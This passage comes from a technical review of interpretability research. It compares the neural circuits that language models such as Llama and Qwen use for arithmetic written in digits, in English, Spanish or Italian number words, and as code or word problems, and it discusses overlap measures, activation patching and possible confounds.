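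$$J = \frac{s}{2 - s}, \qquad s = \frac{2J}{1 + J}.$$

For English, $J = 0.145$ gives $s \approx 0.25$, so the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their units. Two random sets of 1% would share 1% of their members, which gives a Jaccard overlap of $0.01/1.99$, or about 0.005. In a model with 400,000 MLP units, each circuit would have 4,000 units, and the two would share about 1,000, compared with 40 expected by chance.

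| Notation | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit | Approximate share of each circuit in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |
| Random units | | 0.005 | 1% |

All three overlaps are well above chance, and the ranking of the languages is the same in every model. But random units are an easy baseline to beat. If the important units were all in a quarter of the layers, two random sets from those layers would have an overlap of 0.02. Units that help with any prediction at the last token would raise the overlap further. The overlap between the digit circuit and the circuit for an unrelated task would be a better baseline. Researchers could also estimate the realistic maximum by splitting the digit problems in half and comparing the circuits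 found with each half.

The paired problems also limit what these circuits can include. Both versions contain the same operands, so a unit that responds to 44 regardless of the operator has the same activation in each and gets a score of zero. The method finds units involved in applying the operation and choosing the answer, but it may miss a neuron that represents forty-four in both notations.

### Circuit overlap and correct answers

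Models whose English circuit overlaps more with their digit circuit also tend to solve more English problems. Across the 13 models, the correlation is 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian correlation is not statistically significant. Larger or better-trained models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy, so comparing individual problems within a model is more useful.

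For each word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the units in the digit circuit. This total, the problem's loading, estimates how much those units contributed to the model's preference. Problems that a model solved had higher loadings than those it missed. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median values of about 0.3 to 0.4. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was very low, but a high loading did not guarantee a correct answer.

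The researchers confirmed this pattern by patching activations. As the model read the swapped problem, they overwrote the activations of the digit circuit's units with those from the original problem and measured how much of the original preference returned. The model tended to solve the problems where more of the preference returned. This relation was significant in 32 of 38 combinations of model and notation, and it was much weaker for random units from the same layers.

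The relation might still partly reflect how easy a problem is. Two-term sums are presumably easier than three-term ones, and the model may also process them more consistently. The researchers compared the loading with measures of the model's confidence and with probes trained to predict correctness, but they did not report a comparison that held the number of terms constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness on English problems, about the same as the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction (11.9%). For Spanish, it explained 5.3%, against 20.4% for uncertainty. In all three languages, the loading added information beyond the other measures.

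Another result affects how to interpret the low overlap for Spanish and Italian. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues built one digit circuit from digit problems the model solved and another from those it got wrong. Loadings on the first circuit correlated with correctness in the three languages at 0.30 to 0.38. Loadings on the second did not predict correctness, so the circuit derived from failures evidently captures little of the model's arithmetic.

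The median model got more than 90% of the Italian problems wrong, so most Italian circuits reflect what models do when they fail. These circuits could have little in common with the digit circuit even if models used the digit circuit for every Italian problem they got right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also built samples in which 80% of the answers were correct in every notation. On these samples, each notation's circuit predicted correctness in all the others, as expected if the notations share a mechanism. The researchers did not report the Jaccard overlaps for these samples, so it is unclear how much of the gap between English and Italian comes from accuracy.

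### Token counts and the notation of the answer

Number words usually take more tokens than digits, which might explain some of the drop in accuracy. But accuracy fell in the same order in every model, from digits to English, Spanish and Italian, allowing for ties between the languages. This held for both Llama 3, which encodes 444 as one token, and Qwen3, which uses three, so the advantage of digits doesn't depend on having a single token for the whole number.

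The effect of token counts on accuracy in other scripts also seems too small to explain the drop. Reddy and colleagues estimated that each extra token per digit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.82. The drop from 87.4% to 36.4% divides the odds by about 12, which would take 12 to 13 extra tokens per digit. Their estimate comes mostly from larger models and may not apply exactly, but "forty-four" has far fewer extra tokens than that.

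Tokenization could still contribute to the difference between Spanish and Italian. Spanish writes 44 as three words, "cuarenta y cuatro", while Italian joins them into "quarantaquattro", which a tokenizer may split in an unhelpful place. The researchers also dropped problems whose original and swapped versions had different numbers of tokens. In a model where "più" (plus) and "meno" (minus) have different numbers of tokens, only three-term problems with one of each would remain, so the Italian circuit would come from a different mix of problems than the digit circuit.

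The notation of the answer is probably more important. Each prompt began with one worked example in the same notation, so a model that read "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" was apparently meant to write "sixty-six". Because MLPs at the last token carry information about the result, the digit circuit may include many neurons that promote digit tokens. Those neurons would do little to help the model write "sixty", so the circuits would overlap less even if the model added the numbers in the same way.

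The position of the measurement adds to this problem. Llama 3 needs the complete answer at the last token of the prompt to write 66, but only the tens to begin writing "sixty-six". The neurons that work out the final six could be active one token later, where de Varda and colleagues did not score them. In Qwen3, the first answer token is a single digit when the problem is in digits, so if this effect is large, the digit and English circuits should overlap more than in Llama 3. Comparing the two models would be an easy first check.

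If the overlap rises sharply when the model reads "forty-four plus twenty-two" but has to answer "66", much of the original difference came from writing the answer. If it stays near 0.145, the difference arises earlier.

### Connections shared by digit and spelled-out sums

Kisako and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for arithmetic and language, and included arithmetic problems in both notations. They gave five models three-term problems such as "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", and the models had to answer in the same notation as the question. The corrupted prompt was a different problem with the same number of tokens, so both operands and operators could change. Their circuits can therefore include parts that read the numbers, which the sign swap tends to cancel out.

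They scored the connections between heads and MLP blocks instead of individual neurons. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the largest scores, replaced the activity on all the others with values from the corrupted prompt, and measured

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's output score for the correct answer minus its score for the corrupted prompt's answer. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted run. The test for sharing was to find a circuit using digit problems and then apply it to spelled-out ones.

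The table gives the faithfulness of four kinds of circuit on spelled-out problems. The last column averages the faithfulness of the circuits for subject–verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and naming a word's category.

| Model | Circuit from spelled-out sums | Circuit from digit sums | Circuit for spelling out an expression | Average of three language circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
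| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

On spelled-out sums, the digit circuit does better than the circuit found with those sums in Gemma, and almost as well in the other models. Some of this performance is not specific to arithmetic, since even the language circuit for choosing a pronoun recovers a fair amount of it. On a scale where the average language circuit scores 0% and the spelled-out circuit scores 100%, the digit circuit scores about 80 to 94% in the Llama and Qwen models.

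The fourth column makes the result harder to interpret. Its circuit comes from spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three", which requires no calculation, yet it also recovers most of the effect in the Llama and Qwen models. The digit and spelled-out circuits may therefore share connections for reading an expression as well as for solving it. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit of 2.5% gives the spelling circuit more connections than it needs. When they instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 for its own task in Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuit transferred less well to other tasks.

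The test transfers only the list of connections. All the activations come from spelled-out problems, so the result shows that information about both notations passes through many of the same connections. As with shared heads, the two notations could be encoded along different axes.

The researchers also measured how many connections the circuits share. Overlap was generally low, though relatively high between the circuits for digit and spelled-out sums. The researchers suggest that a small number of connections contribute much of the computation in several tasks, and that counting all connections equally therefore underestimates how much the tasks share.

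The models were far more accurate here than in de Varda and colleagues' experiment. Llama-3.1-8B got 85.2% of the spelled-out sums right, compared with at most 38% in any of the three languages in that experiment. But the operands were smaller, at most 50, and Kisako and colleagues scored only the first answer token, so "twenty" would count as correct when the answer was "twenty-seven". In Qwen3-8B, they found that scoring complete answers hardly changed how well other circuits worked on spelled-out sums. Because the models solved more of these problems, their circuits reflect working arithmetic more than the Spanish and Italian circuits do.

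### Shared neurons in equations, word problems and code

Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculation as an equation, a short word problem and Python code. The word problems almost certainly use digits, since the description does not mention number words. Llama was also chosen for its single-token numbers, an advantage that would not apply to a number word like "forty-four", and the answer was always one token. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about notation, but it shows how much the circuit can vary when the notation stays the same.

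*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. Each neuron responds to some simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and the combined effects of many neurons usually produce the right answer.

The researchers used only problems the model had solved. For each format and operation, they ranked the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards at the last token, first with attribution patching and then with exact patching. They defined the shared circuit as the neurons near the top of the ranking in all three formats.

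To test whether the shared neurons are sufficient, they replaced the activations of all the other MLP neurons in these layers with their averages. In Llama-3-8B, addition and subtraction recovered almost fully when they took roughly the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer for each format and kept only those the formats had in common. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. To test whether the shared neurons are necessary, they replaced only the shared neurons' activations, and performance fell quickly. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

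Two details make the first test easier to pass. The attention heads and all the earlier layers remained intact, so the operands still reached the last token normally. The measure of success was also lenient, because it divided the correct answer's output score by the highest score of any token. If the correct answer scored 18 and a wrong answer scored 20, the result would be 0.9, even though the model would output the wrong answer.

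The researchers then looked at calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about the top 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions written as equations, whether the activations came from code or from word problems. For multiplication, it repaired 80 to 85%. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none of the failures.

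### A restored computation or a copied answer

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the models fail because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, and that copying activations from a successful run restores the right one. But both runs have the same correct answer because they contain the same calculation. If the neurons already hold that answer in the successful run, copying their activations would repair the failed run without restoring any computation.

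A mismatched control could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model solves 23 + 45 in code but not as an equation, and copying activations from the code version into the equation version makes it write 68. The control would instead copy activations from a different problem that the model solved in code, such as 31 + 11. The model should still write 68 if the activations switch on a procedure that works on the equation's own operands, but it should write 42 if they contain an answer.

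The researchers describe a mismatched condition of this kind, but in their results they discuss only the matched and random transfers. The random transfer confirms that the chosen neurons matter, but both explanations predict this. The other evidence points towards a copied answer. In Llama-3-8B, a probe can read the answer at the last token with more than 50% accuracy from layer 19 of 32, and many of the copied neurons are in that layer or later. Most of the patterns Naganna and colleagues identified for the shared neurons also concern the result, such as its range or its last digit. For addition in Llama-3-8B, these make up about 81% of the labels in code and 75% in word problems.

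A copied answer would still show that neurons which promote 68 at the end of a code prompt also promote it at the end of an equation, without any rotation. But the original failure could lie anywhere earlier in the network. For example, the attention heads might have brought the wrong operand to the last token, and a late copy of the right answer would hide that mistake. Showing that formats share a way of calculating requires the mismatched result, or a repair that works in layers before the answer can be read.

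Accuracy also differs between the formats, even though they all use the same digits. Llama-3.2-1B solved 21% of multiplications written as equations but 73% of those written in code. A large drop in accuracy can therefore occur without number words, so a comparison between notations needs to keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible.

### Why low overlap and strong sharing are compatible

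The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result. This may explain why a quarter of the top units were shared in one, while shared neurons repaired nearly every failed addition in another.

| | de Varda and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues (2026) | Naganna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Digits or number words | Digits or English words | Equation, word problem or code |
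| Notation of the answer | Apparently changes with the question | Changes with the question | Digits throughout |
| Problems used to find circuits | Mostly wrong in words | 41 to 85% correct in words | Only correct ones |
| Parts compared | MLP units at the last token, all layers | Connections throughout the network | MLP neurons at the last token, layer 16 onwards |
| Main measure | Number of units in common | Performance of one circuit on another task | Performance of the units in common |

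The choice of layers alone could explain much of the difference. Naganna and colleagues examined the layers where the model is about to output the same digit token for all three formats, so the shared output would make the neurons similar there even if earlier processing differed. De Varda and colleagues included every layer, and their models were apparently about to output different tokens.

The main metrics also measure different things. Suppose two circuits of 1,000 units each share only their 250 strongest units. Their Jaccard overlap is 250/1,750, or 0.14, almost the same as for English, even if the shared units account for 70% of the total effect. Naganna and colleagues found that the overlap between formats was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell when they included weaker ones. De Varda and colleagues could check for the same pattern by comparing the top 0.1%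 of units.

The raw overlaps may not be very different. Naganna and colleagues' shared circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B has 784 neurons, or 49 in each of 16 layers. If these come from the 200 top-ranked neurons they kept per layer, about a quarter of each format's neurons are common to all three formats. Overlap among three formats is a stricter test than overlap between two, so this isn't directly comparable with the quarter that digits and English share. Still, it suggests that a modest overlap is normal even when the numbers are written in the same digits, and that 0.145 is weak evidence for separate arithmetic in words.

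The most direct support for a common mechanism for digits and English number words comes from experiments that measure function. Digit circuits work nearly as well on spelled-out sums as circuits found using the spelled-out sums themselves, and models solve English problems correctly more often when they make more use of the digit circuit. Neither experiment copied activations from a digit problem into a spelled-out one, so the same parts may handle the two notations along partly different axes. The models solved too few Spanish and Italian problems for the low overlap to show whether they have a separate mechanism for those languages or hardly any working mechanism.
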